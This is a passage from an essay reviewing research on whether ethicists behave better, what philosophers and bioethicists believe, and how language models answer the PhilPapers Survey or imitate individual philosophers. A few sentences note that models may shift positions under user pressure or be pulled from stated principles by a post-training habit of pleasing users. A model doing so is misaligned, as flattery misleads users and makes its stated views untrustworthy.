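Klugman, in *Are ethicists more or less ethical*, objects that the surveys treat an arbitrary list of behaviours as the criteria of an ethical life. A kind and brave person can still forget to renew a membership. Schwitzgebel and Rust chose behaviours they could count, and they concede that they did not study whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or better resist false ideologies. They do have evidence that most ethicists accept the norms behind the behaviours they chose, including the disputed ones about meat and membership. When they left those two out of a summary score, ethicists still scored between the other two groups, at 3.0 out of 5 against 2.8 and 3.1.

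Klugman also distrusts self-report, with good reason. Of 122 professors who said they answered every student email, only 31% had replied to all three of the researchers' messages. But inflated answers would hide a difference between the groups only if ethicists inflated theirs less, and Schwitzgebel and Rust found no sign of that. At least one answer looked suspicious for 56% of the ethicists and the same share of the other philosophers. The votes, emails and conference records don't depend on self-report.

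Some of Klugman's other objections are mistaken. Klugman worries that a respondent whose mother had died would look neglectful, and that a man legally barred from giving blood would look selfish. The American survey let people report both situations, and its main comparisons excluded those who did. Klugman's complaint about averaging scores on a nine-point scale is partly fair, but Schwitzgebel and Rust shared the concern and relied mainly on the proportions of respondents who rated an action good, neutral or bad.

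The comparison groups are a harder problem. Professors may be unusually similar in how they vote and answer email, whatever they teach. Klugman also points out that the surveys define ethicists as philosophers, which leaves out many of the people who advise hospitals on real cases. The studies can isolate the effect of moral reflection only if ethicists reflect on their own lives more than their colleagues do and were otherwise similar to them to begin with. A specialist in the logic of moral language, for example, may reflect on her own conduct no more than a chemist does. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that all three surveys test the effect of being an ethicist rather than the effect of moral reflection.

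Schwitzgebel and Rust could check a few of these worries. Ethicists' summary scores varied no more than anyone else's, so very good and very bad ethicists were not cancelling each other out in the average. Applied ethicists behaved no better than specialists in abstract theory, though the samples were small. Consequentialists, whom people often associate with vegetarianism, were about as likely as deontologists and virtue ethicists to have eaten meat the night before.

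### Why ethicists might behave like everyone else

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt cites the findings as support for the view that intuition and emotion drive moral opinion and behaviour, while reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. He compares reasoning to a lawyer who argues for whatever the client wants. If Haidt is right, much of the ethics literature consists of skilled defences of what the writers already felt, and a model would learn how to defend a moral view more reliably than it would learn any wisdom behind that view.

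The survey results on voting are what we would expect if ethicists adjusted their principles to suit their habits. Ethicists voted no more often than other professors, but those who thought voting especially good did vote more (a correlation of 0.36, against 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for other professors). The results on eating meat fit this explanation badly, because someone looking for an excuse to eat meat would be unlikely to conclude that eating it is wrong.

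Rust and Schwitzgebel think Haidt may be right, but they describe four other explanations that leave reasoning a real influence on conduct.

One explanation is that reflection helps only with the subjects an ethicist works on. Someone who writes about pollution may litter less without becoming better at answering email. This would explain why environmental ethics sessions were tidier, although tidy people may also be drawn to environmental ethics. It would also mean that the literature on animals and charity could improve how a model handles those subjects, but would help little with the many parts of life that philosophers rarely discuss.

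Another possibility is that ethicists get better at telling what is permissible without doing more good. Rust and Schwitzgebel imagine someone on the couch while a spouse washes the dishes. He knows it would be better to help, but wonders whether he may stay put, given that he had the longer day. If careful thought gets him off the couch about as often as it lets him stay there, he will break fewer real duties but do no more housework overall.

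A third explanation is that ethicists started out different from other people. Perhaps people with weak moral intuitions are unusually drawn to ethics because they have to work out what others simply feel, and their studies bring them up to average. If so, the ethics literature could be quite effective even though ethicists behave no better than anyone else. Rust and Schwitzgebel offer no direct evidence for this explanation, but their comparisons can't rule it out.

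Finally, reasoning may do about as much harm as good. For example, one ethicist might decide to vote because of it, while another might use it to rationalise keeping a library book.

Rust and Schwitzgebel decline to choose among these explanations, and comparing existing professors probably can't show which is correct. That would require an experiment in which researchers change what people study and then observe what they do.

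### Students who studied the ethics of eating meat

For a long time there was almost no evidence on whether ethics classes change students' behavior. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on donations to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, but they were too limited to support a conclusion.

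Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) then ran a controlled study under the same title. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article on the assigned topic, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant. The researchers then used campus food purchases to see what students ate.

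Among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, meat's share of purchases fell from 52% to 45%, while the control group's purchases did not change. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, a report on an early presentation of the study, adds that two months of data showed no sign of a rebound. The seven-point drop is modest, but it followed a single article and one class.

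In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) had 730 students read James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" and discuss it in small groups. Half also watched a campaign video with footage from factory farms. The students again ate less meat afterwards. All of them did the reading, so the study could not compare them with students who had no lesson.

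These experiments are better evidence about cause and effect than the comparisons of professors, because the researchers decided who studied what. Students who were already giving up meat couldn't choose the class on it. The results are evidence that moral argument sometimes affects conduct, but they don't show that it usually does. Meat may be a special case, since it is also the issue on which ethicists in other countries reported behaving differently.

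Schwitzgebel and colleagues also could not tell which part of the teaching had changed the students' behaviour. It could have been the philosopher's argument, the facts about farming, the video, or an hour among classmates who took the question seriously, whereas a model in pretraining gets only the texts.

### Judgements that change with the order of cases

Perhaps ethicists are experts at judging cases, however they behave. Judging well includes ignoring irrelevant factors, and the order in which someone reads two cases doesn't affect what is right in either.

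Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave pairs of cases to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. One pair consisted of two versions of the trolley case. In the first, you save five people by switching the track, and in the second, you save them by pushing one person into the trolley's path. Many people accept the switch and reject the push, but those who consider the push first are more likely to judge the two acts alike, as if their disapproval of the push carried over to the switch.

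The order in which cases were presented affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. This was true of cases about harm as a means or as a side effect, about acts and omissions, and about moral luck, where two people behave equally carelessly but only one causes a death. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Rust and Schwitzgebel take this as evidence that philosophers, perhaps especially those with doctorates in ethics, may tend to adopt principles that justify judgements an experimenter has secretly influenced.

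Philosophers answering a quick questionnaire may not be using their expertise, so in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. They used a trolley problem and a choice between two responses to a deadly disease, which they described either by the lives saved or by the deaths. The delay did not reduce how much the order of the cases or their wording affected participants' judgments. Philosophers who reported expertise on these issues, or a stable opinion about them, were no less affected.

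In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases the ethicists did slightly better than the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this was too little to support the usual claim that expertise protects philosophers' judgements from irrelevant influences.

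Published work may be less affected by the order of cases than these quick judgements are. A philosopher can spend years on an article, and a critic who learned the cases in a different order can object to it. A short delay in an experiment does not reproduce that process well. But if a whole profession learns its famous cases in the same order, its critics may share the same bias. A model would then learn the resulting principle like any other, with nothing to indicate that a different order might have led to a different principle.

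### How far ethicists resemble models

Ethicists often have something to lose by following their principles. Giving 5.9% of a salary to charity is expensive, and giving up meat means changing decades-old habits. A model has no salary and no appetite for meat, so it gives up nothing when it plans a week of vegetarian meals for a user. The gap between what ethicists recommend and what they do may exist mostly because of the sacrifices involved. If so, it is weak evidence about whether a model would have the same gap.

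Models can still face similar pressures. A goal in a simulated office, or a habit of pleasing users that post-training has rewarded, could pull a model away from a principle it can state clearly. Those pressures come from the developer and the task, so we can't estimate their strength from studies of what ethics professors eat.

A language model learns from what ethicists write, and their articles contain little about their everyday behaviour. An article may argue against factory farming, but it will rarely record what the writer eats. Ethicists' behaviour, good or bad, would therefore not determine whether the literature is a good influence on a model. The finding that the American ethicists had stricter principles than their colleagues on meat, charity and organ donation is more relevant, because articles do convey principles.

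Ethicists also chose their profession, so nobody can tell whether ethics changed them or attracted people who were already different. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on moral philosophy would avoid this problem, because researchers would choose the training data, just as they assigned the students' reading.

But most of the students presumably disliked the thought of animals in pain before they read the article, and an argument could connect that feeling to what they ate for lunch. A network has no concerns when pretraining starts. Fine-tuning an assistant on the same article would be a closer parallel, because an assistant already has some tendencies that the argument could affect.

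The share of student emails that professors said they answered correlated at only 0.14 with their actual replies. This suggests that anyone testing a language model's conduct would need to check the model's description of that conduct against what it does.

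## Surveys of what moral philosophers believe and who they are

If a model takes its moral views from philosophers, it matters what philosophers believe, and whether they believe it because of good arguments or because of the kind of people who enter the profession. The largest source of evidence on both questions is the PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and again, with a larger survey, in 2020.

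### How the 2020 survey worked

Bourget and Chalmers emailed 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. About four-fifths of those emailed held regular academic posts in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK or the US, and the rest worked elsewhere but had published in English.

Everyone received the same 40 main questions and ten more picked at random from a pool of 60. About half the respondents chose to answer all 100. Each question was a short label with a few options, such as "Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism?" Respondents could accept an option, lean toward it, endorse several options or write in their own. The percentages below combine "accept" with "lean toward" and leave out people who skipped a question or did not know the issue.

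Most respondents were not ethicists, and a logician's answer about normative theory counted as much as that of someone who had written books on it. The survey therefore measures the views of the whole profession and is only indirect evidence about the smaller group who write the ethics literature.

### Where philosophers agree and where they split

The organisers published the full figures in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. These are the ones that matter most for ethics:

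| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Normative theory | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Are there objective moral facts? (moral realism) | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Does judging an act right necessarily motivate? | Yes (internalism) 41%, no (externalism) 39% |
| Trolley: switch the track, killing one to save five? | Switch 63%, don't switch 13% |
| Footbridge: push one man to his death to save five? | Push 22%, don't push 56% |
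| Eating animals in ordinary circumstances | Meat permissible 48%, only animal products permissible 26%, neither permissible 18% |
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible 82%, impermissible 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75%, permissible 18% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible 64%, impermissible 19% |
| Would you enter a machine that simulates a happy life? | No 77%, yes 13% |

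Respondents are even more divided over normative theory than they appear, because many endorsed more than one family of theories. Only 25% chose virtue ethics alone, 21% consequentialism alone and 20% deontology alone. The remaining third gave mixed or other answers.

Philosophers disagree about what makes acts right, but most agree about abortion and the death penalty. No single theory has enough supporters to produce those majorities. Either the theories lead to the same conclusions in these cases, or many philosophers reach their conclusions some other way. A language model should learn these practical conclusions more easily than the theory, because text prediction rewards it for matching the balance of opinion, which is more one-sided on the practical questions.

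But a model learns from published work, where the balance of views can differ from that in a poll. A philosopher who sees nothing wrong with eating meat has little reason to write an article about it, so the published work may lean further against meat than the profession does. Consistent with this, among respondents who chose a listed option, 41% of applied ethicists thought eating meat permissible, compared with 55% of other philosophers. Specialists in normative ethics were also more likely than their colleagues to favor deontology (49% against 37%) and to think that morality consists of general principles (76% against 59%).

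The survey also replicated, in a much larger group, the finding that the order of the trolley and footbridge cases changes philosophers' answers. Among those who would not push the man, 33% also refused to switch the track if they had seen the footbridge case first, compared with 16% if they had seen it second. The organisers then looked for order effects between every other pair of questions. They found only one more result strong enough to stand out among 9,900 comparisons, and it linked two questions with no obvious connection. The trolley cases may therefore be unusually sensitive to order. This is somewhat reassuring about philosophers' judgement in general, though these are also the cases that philosophers and psychologists have written about repeatedly.

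### What changed between 2009 and 2020

Thirty questions appeared in both surveys. To compare the two sets of answers fairly, Bourget and Chalmers used only 2020 answers from 100 departments like those in the first survey, and counted only people who endorsed a single option.

Little had changed. Support for moral realism rose from 56% to 60%. The share who would switch the track fell from 68% to 66%, and the share who would not rose from 8% to 12%. Externalism about moral motivation overtook internalism, 33% to 30%. Consequentialism and deontology each lost two or three points, but the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several theories, which probably explains some of the decline.

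Some individuals changed their minds. Among people who answered both surveys, the share who would switch the track fell from 75% in 2009 to 67% in 2020, and the share who favored only consequentialism fell from 29% to 24%. Even in this group, support for most positions changed by less than two points.

The questions on meat, abortion and capital punishment were new in 2020, so the surveys can't show whether opinions on them have changed. Younger philosophers were more likely to believe that eating any animal product is wrong. The correlation with year of birth was 0.27, the strongest link between age and any answer that the organisers listed. If younger philosophers keep that view, the literature will probably become more critical of animal farming. A model trained on several decades of articles would learn a mixture of the older and newer opinions.

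### Who writes the ethics literature

About 21% of the respondents who gave their gender were women. Women were less likely than men to take part, so their share of the profession is somewhat higher. In the departments compared over time, women's share of respondents rose from 17% to 22%.

In *Women in Philosophy* (2017), Eric Schwitzgebel and Carolyn Dicey Jennings combined faculty lists, job placements, conference programmes, authorship in leading journals and several other measures. They found that ethics, including political philosophy, was a little closer to gender parity than other areas of philosophy, but that the gap remained large and by most measures was closing slowly.

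Four out of five respondents to the PhilPapers Survey worked in the six English-speaking countries, and 57% worked in the United States alone. Twelve worked in Brazil, six in South Africa and five in Mexico. These figures partly reflect whom the organisers invited, since a philosopher who publishes only in Portuguese or Chinese could not take part. That restriction is reasonable for a study of the English-language literature, but it means the survey can't show how much moral philosophy exists in other languages.

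About 1,430 of the 1,785 respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking universities and emphasises explicit argument and careful definition. When the organisers asked which dead philosophers they identified with, 238 named Aristotle, 221 Hume and 188 Kant, while seven named Confucius and six the Buddha.

Respondents were well to the left of centre politically, with 53% favouring socialism and 30% capitalism. Atheists outnumbered theists by 67% to 19%.

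English-language philosophers also mostly read one another. Schwitzgebel and three colleagues found in *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy* (2018) that 97% of citations in a sample of articles from elite English-language journals were to work originally written in English. Of those journals' editorial board members, 96% were based in countries where most people speak English. Leading Chinese-language and Spanish-language journals, by contrast, cited work from a range of languages. A developer who adds more English-language philosophy to a training set will therefore get very little of the rest of the world's philosophy, even second-hand.

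### Bioethicists in the United States

A survey of bioethicists asked respondents about their own race, which the PhilPapers Survey didn't. Bioethicists study moral questions in medicine and biology, and many trained in law, medicine or theology instead of philosophy. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey, which covered 824 bioethicists in the US and found the field less diverse than the American population and than other academic disciplines. Nearly 80% identified as white alone, compared with 64% of American adults, according to figures BioEdge (2025) quotes from the study. About 87% described themselves as politically liberal, and nearly two-thirds had a parent with an advanced degree.

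Women, however, made up 53% of the sample, according to *At the Table or On the Menu* (Cranston, 2024), a hostile commentary on the results. A profession can evidently have gender balance and still be narrow in its politics and social class.

Bioethicists' opinions also differ from the public's, though they aren't always more permissive. Pierson and colleagues found bioethicists more likely than other Americans to think abortion permissible but less likely to accept compensation for organ donors. Only 15% of the bioethicists approved of paying for organs such as kidneys.

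*Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala, 2024) reports a second survey, of 200 authors and editors from bioethics journals, probably including many outside the US. This sample is closer to the people whose writing a model would be trained on. Among them, 77.5% thought abortion permissible, compared with 87% of the American bioethicists and 82% of the philosophers, and 85.5% opposed the death penalty. Three surveys with different samples and wording have thus found large majorities who think abortion is permissible, and two have found large majorities against capital punishment. A model could plausibly absorb both opinions from the literature.

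The two groups of bioethicists differed more on assisted dying. Among the Americans, 59% said that clinicians may help patients end their own lives, while 73.5% of the authors and editors accepted voluntary active euthanasia, in which someone else ends the patient's life at the patient's request. The higher figure for euthanasia is odd, because euthanasia is the more demanding practice to accept. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference, but people who publish on euthanasia may also be more favourable to it than people who attend conferences and teach.

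### Philosophers in China

The most useful comparison is a survey of analytic philosophers at Chinese universities, which used 38 of the PhilPapers questions. Researchers recruited through a group of 500 on the messaging service WeChat and received 142 usable replies, 18% of them from women. These philosophers share a method and much of their reading with the English-speaking group. If training alone shaped philosophers' moral views, the two groups should give much the same answers.

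The philosophers surveyed in China agreed with respondents to the PhilPapers Survey on some questions. Moral realism was the leading view in both surveys, and most respondents in both would refuse to push the man off the footbridge. But 76% of the philosophers in China thought eating meat was permissible, compared with 47% in the PhilPapers Survey. In the trolley case, more of them would refuse to switch the track than would switch it, the reverse of the English-speaking result. 47% of the philosophers in China would enter the machine that simulates a happy life.

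The Chinese team suggests that collectivist culture discourages actions that others might condemn, and that a fatalistic strand in Chinese thought favours letting events run their course, but they admit that both ideas are speculative. Their explanation for the result on meat is simpler and better supported by the rest of the evidence.

 

In the survey by Hou and colleagues, almost none of the Chinese professors rated eating meat as morally bad. Philosophers in China rarely treat meat-eating as an academic question, so respondents may have answered from everyday habit.

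The sample was small and not random. The researchers also replaced a longer menu in the original with a ready-made option to "accept a combination of views", which proved very popular, perhaps partly because of the change in format. Neither problem could easily produce a 29-point gap on meat.

### How well background predicts views

If men and women, or Americans and Germans, reach the same conclusions about ethics, then a narrow group of authors would produce much the same literature as a more varied one. The PhilPapers data allow a partial test of this, because the organisers calculated how strongly each answer correlated with respondents' backgrounds.

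Most of the links between philosophers' backgrounds and their views are weak. Working in the US correlated at 0.12 with moral realism, −0.13 with consequentialism and 0.14 with accepting capital punishment. Women were somewhat less likely than men to approve of eating meat (−0.16), capital punishment (−0.15) and switching the track in the trolley problem (−0.13). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one thing that goes along with the other, so gender accounts for less than 3% of the variation in views about meat.

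Small correlations can still matter when one group is scarce. If we treat the answer on meat as a simple yes or no, the gap between men and women is roughly

gap ≈ r × √(q(1 − q)) / √(p(1 − p)),

where r is the size of the correlation, q the share who approve of eating meat and p the share of women. With r = 0.16, q = 0.48 and p = 0.21, the gap comes to about 20 percentage points. A profession with equal numbers of men and women would then approve of eating meat by about 42% instead of 48%, assuming that the women who joined resembled those already there. That would be a visible change, but it wouldn't transform the debate.

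Religion is a much stronger predictor. Belief in God correlated at −0.65 with thinking abortion permissible. Räsänen and colleagues found that 60.5% of theists among the authors and editors they surveyed rejected the claim that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of atheists. On euthanasia, the figures were 75% and 3.7%. If the sample had been half theist and half atheist, about 35% would have rejected the claim about abortion instead of 20.5%. The large majority who think abortion permissible therefore depends partly on how few religious people work in the field.

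It doesn't follow that the majority is mistaken. Some philosophers may have given up religion because of arguments they met in their work. But existing beliefs clearly also influence which field people enter. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78% of those who chose a listed answer were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and many presumably chose the subject because they already believed. The survey can't separate these explanations.

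The survey also cannot detect the effect of anything that nearly all respondents share. Almost all of them have spent years in a university philosophy department and publish in English. A habit of thought common to all of them would produce no correlation, however much it shaped their answers. It would show up only in a comparison with outsiders, and the Chinese results on meat and the trolley case suggest that such habits exist.

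### Do intuitions differ between groups?

Much moral philosophy rests on intuitions, or immediate judgements about particular cases. For example, a philosopher describes the footbridge case, expects readers to feel that pushing the man is wrong, and rejects any theory that implies otherwise. If people elsewhere react differently, the argument works only for readers like the author.

Joshua Knobe of Yale University thinks this worry has turned out to be mostly unfounded. His *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019) cites 30 studies in which different groups showed the same patterns of judgement. Knobe says it was reasonable to expect large differences before anyone had done this research. In a long review, Knobe (2021) extends the argument and concludes that intuitions are stable across situations as well as groups.

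Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call this account seriously mistaken and say it rests on a misleading picture of the research. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, they cite 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report differences between groups. Knobe, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, accepts that the differences are real but replies that the same studies also show intuitions to be surprisingly robust across groups.

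Counting studies can't settle this, because with enough participants even a tiny difference between two countries will be statistically significant, and a list of studies that found differences doesn't show how large those differences were. The two sides are also asking partly different questions. Knobe is mainly interested in whether an effect that appears in one group also appears in others, while Stich and Machery are interested in whether the groups give the same answers.

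The trolley results show how both can be right. Philosophers in China and in English-speaking countries were both more reluctant to push the man than to switch the track, but the two groups differed in their most common verdict on switching. A model that learned only that pushing seems worse than switching would learn something both groups accept, but if it also learned that one ought to switch, it would adopt a view that most of the Chinese philosophers did not share. Most of the studies in the dispute tested ordinary people, and philosophers' published views have been through years of argument, so the research bears only indirectly on the ethics literature. Still, on present evidence, it seems safer for a model to learn philosophers' contrasts between cases than their verdicts on individual cases.

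### Biased answers and biased questions

A literature can be narrow in the questions it takes up, as well as in the answers compared above. The evidence of an effect is stronger for questions, though the effect is harder to quantify.

Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions for the PhilPapers survey that at least half the invited philosophers would recognise and that worked as multiple choice. They found none from non-Western or non-analytic traditions that met both conditions, and they acknowledge that the result favours traditional issues in English-speaking philosophy. Two of the 100 questions are about runaway trolleys, but none is about what adult children owe their parents, a central topic in Confucian ethics. The Chinese researchers used the same list, and they regret that it left out topics closer to their colleagues' concerns, such as the relationship between heaven and humanity.

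The same thing can happen within one country. In *What and For Whom Is Bioethics?*, an editorial about the American survey, Lee (2024) argues that a narrow range of disciplines and backgrounds shapes bioethics. Leah Pierson, the survey's lead author, says in an article by the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that people with similar lives lack the range of experience that complex ethical problems require. A field whose members mostly grew up with highly educated parents might give sound answers about euthanasia but pay too little attention to, for example, patients who can't take a day off work to see a doctor.

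Philosophers in English-speaking countries have argued about animals since the 1970s, and many now hold views that few people held before. If those views are right, the literature's preoccupation with animals is also a strength, and a model could inherit it. The Chinese results suggest that philosophers tend to accept the customary answer where they don't ask the question.

Biased answers are also easier to correct than unasked questions. A reader who suspects that philosophers are too hostile to the death penalty can look up the opposing case, which the literature contains because philosophers like to state views they reject. If philosophers never ask a question, the reader has nothing to look up. When a user asks whether to move abroad for a job, a model trained heavily on this literature might discuss autonomy and well-being at length and never mention an ageing mother. Researchers who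 give models the PhilPapers questions can check for borrowed answers, but they would miss that kind of omission because the survey leaves out the same topic.

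## Surveys answered by models, compared with philosophers and the public

If a model learned its moral views from philosophers, it should agree with them even where the public doesn't. Researchers can check this by giving models questionnaires that people have already answered, including the PhilPapers Survey. Collecting the answers is easy, but tracing them to a source is much harder because the same opinion can appear in a journal article, a blog post and the instructions a company gives to the people who rate its model's replies.

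### Models as respondents to the PhilPapers Survey

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave various models the 2020 survey. According to the university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, most of them often agreed with one another, even on questions that divide philosophers. This was surprising because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different.

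On some questions the models' answers also differed from those of the largest group of philosophers. The models' answers favoured vegetarianism or veganism, for example, whereas 48% of philosophers think eating meat is permissible. Freeborn notes that the models' answers tended to match the views of two communities. One is effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The other is the "Bayesian rationalists", who treat beliefs as probabilities to revise as evidence comes in, and who gather on internet forums more than in philosophy departments.

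Agreement among models doesn't necessarily mean that they learned a consensus among philosophers. Ten models that had each learned the same 60–40 split among philosophers would all agree if each gave its most probable answer. If each instead sampled its answer in those proportions, all ten would agree less than 1% of the time (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰).

The models' answers on meat could reflect the balance of opinion in print, where critics of meat-eating are probably over-represented. If the models had learned the balance of opinion among philosophers, they would have sided with the largest group.

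Models also give similar answers on subjects outside philosophy. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares open-ended answers from 23 models with people's answers in 13 languages. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.75 between different models and about 0.66 between different people. The gap appeared in every language, so English-centred training can't be the whole explanation. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a critique of earlier research on the same question, argues that such scores can't separate shared ideas from the effects of the prompt and a shared writing style. Style matters less in the PhilPapers Survey, which offers a fixed list of positions, but the prompt could still push every model in the same direction.

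Freeborn is wary of calling the models' answers beliefs. Models often play whatever character a prompt suggests, their answers may be inconsistent, and they may change position under pressure from the user. Freeborn claims only that the survey shows the stances models express in the kind of conversation most users have with them. The results still matter because people ask models about these subjects, but they do not show whether a model would act on what it says about animals.

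### Models imitating individual philosophers

Some social scientists use models as cheap substitutes for survey respondents. They describe a person to the model and ask it to answer as that person would, a method they call silicon sampling. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested whether the method works for philosophers, whose disagreements are unusually well documented.

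Shi and Haupt collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers, who had posted 5,281 answers to the survey's 100 questions. The profiles also listed each philosopher's specialisms, interests, and where and when they earned a doctorate. Each model received this background information and answered the questions in the philosopher's place. Shi and Haupt placed all the answers on a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), with steps of 0.25 for leaning one way or the other. They then calculated the variance for each question, which is the average squared distance from the mean answer.

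| Who answered | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between background and view |
|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

The real philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' imitations. A typical human answer was about one step from the average, which is the distance between leaning towards a view and accepting it. A typical GPT-5.1 answer was about two-thirds of a step from the average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher on ten of the questions.

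The models also relied too heavily on a philosopher's specialism. In GPT-5.1's answers, working on the philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with holding that personal identity is biological, so that you survive as long as a certain living organism does. The full PhilPapers Survey shows no significant link between the two. The strongest correlation that Shi and Haupt give for the full survey is 0.29, between working on metaphysics and a view about what exists. Squaring the two correlations gives the share of variation that specialism accounts for, which is about 86% for GPT-5.1 and 8% for the human philosophers.

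Some of the stereotypes exaggerated a real tendency. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points. GPT-5.1 also correctly associated the philosophy of religion strongly with belief in God.

The models clearly exaggerated the influence of specialism, but the contrast between 0.93 and 0.29 is an uncertain measure of how much. Shi and Haupt's own 277 philosophers produced a correlation as high as 0.57, though this could easily be noise. Only about 53 of them answered any given question, and 9,000 tests on samples of that size should produce a correlation of about 0.5 somewhere by chance alone. GPT-5.1 gave more answers, so chance would explain a correlation of only about 0.33. The figure of 0.29 may also be too low. Philosophers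 of religion are so much more likely to be theists (78% against 17%) that this correlation alone would exceed 0.29 if even 4% of respondents specialised in the subject.

Shi and Haupt also calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, and compared the pattern among human philosophers with each model's. Philosophers who think the mind is physical, for example, tend to be atheists. The best match, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 0.16 on a measure where 1 would be perfect. Shi and Haupt conclude that models group questions by surface topic, whereas philosophers' views are linked across distant subjects. This part of the study is weaker. If the human answers were spread evenly, only about ten philosophers would have answered both questions in any pair (277 × 0.19²), and a correlation based on ten people is mostly noise, so even a model that imitated philosophers perfectly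 would have scored badly.

The main finding, that models vary too little, may partly reflect the temperature setting rather than a failure to learn. Shi and Haupt set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always give its most probable answer. If a group of philosophers split 60–40 on a question, a model that had learned the split would show a variance of 0 at this setting, instead of the 0.24 it would show if it drew answers in the right proportions. Shi and Haupt leave the effect of temperature to future work. The human variance figure may also be somewhat high, because philosophers chose which questions to answer and may have skipped those on which they had no firm opinion.

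### Fine-tuning on philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt also tried to improve one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by fine-tuning it on 3,434 examples from 226 philosophers. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model to make the preferred of two answers more probable relative to the other. The preferred answer was the philosopher's own, and the other was its opposite.

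The results were mixed. The spread of correlations between questions became much more like the human one, and a standard measure of the mismatch fell by 60%. The typical error on applied ethics questions also fell, from 0.54 to 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. But the variance dropped by a third, and every philosopher received the same answer on fifteen questions, up from seven.

Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have overfitted, that there may have been too little data, or that DPO itself may favour a single "correct" position. A calculation supports the last suggestion. Suppose that 60 of 100 philosophers with similar profiles accept a view and 40 reject it. The DPO loss is lowest when

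odds of "accept" after training = odds before × (60/40)^(1/β),

where β is a setting that limits how far training can move the model. Shi and Haupt used β = 0.1, so the exponent is 10 and the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A model that started at even odds would end up giving the majority answer 98% of the time. Ordinary text prediction on the same 100 answers would stop at 60%. A short training run won't reach the optimum, but it will move in that direction. So training on an accurate record of a disagreement can still teach a model to express very little of it. Developers use similar methods in post-training, which may be one reason assistants agree with one another so often.

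All these tests measure how well a model imitates other people, not what view it would state itself. A model could rely on crude stereotypes when imitating philosophers of biology and still give a sensible answer when asked for its own opinion. The study is better evidence of what models have learned about the profession. They have learned which positions go with which labels, but not how weak those associations are. That may be because articles rarely mention what their authors think about other subjects. A user who asks such a model what ethicists think will probably get an answer that overstates how much they agree.

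### Advice on giving and careers

The PhilPapers questions are abstract, and few users ask anything like them. *The AIs seem like EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test with two more ordinary questions. On 9 May 2026 the tester asked models where they would donate money if they had some. The tester also asked which jobs are morally best, with an instruction to pick an answer even though people disagree.

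The tester put both questions to seven models in ten configurations, running some models more than once with different amounts of time to think. Each answer received a score from 0 to 3 for how openly it drew on effective altruism. An answer scored 3 if it endorsed the movement by name, 2 if it followed the movement's principles without naming it, 1 if it cited an associated organisation or method with approval, and 0 if it did none of these.

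| Score | Giving money | Best jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

Eight of the ten answers about money put effective global health charities first. Seven of the answers about jobs put work on catastrophic risks from AI first or second, and seven recommended "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). Animal welfare appeared in only three of the answers about money and one of those about jobs. So a model that favours vegetarianism on a philosophy survey doesn't necessarily include animal welfare in its answers about where to give money.

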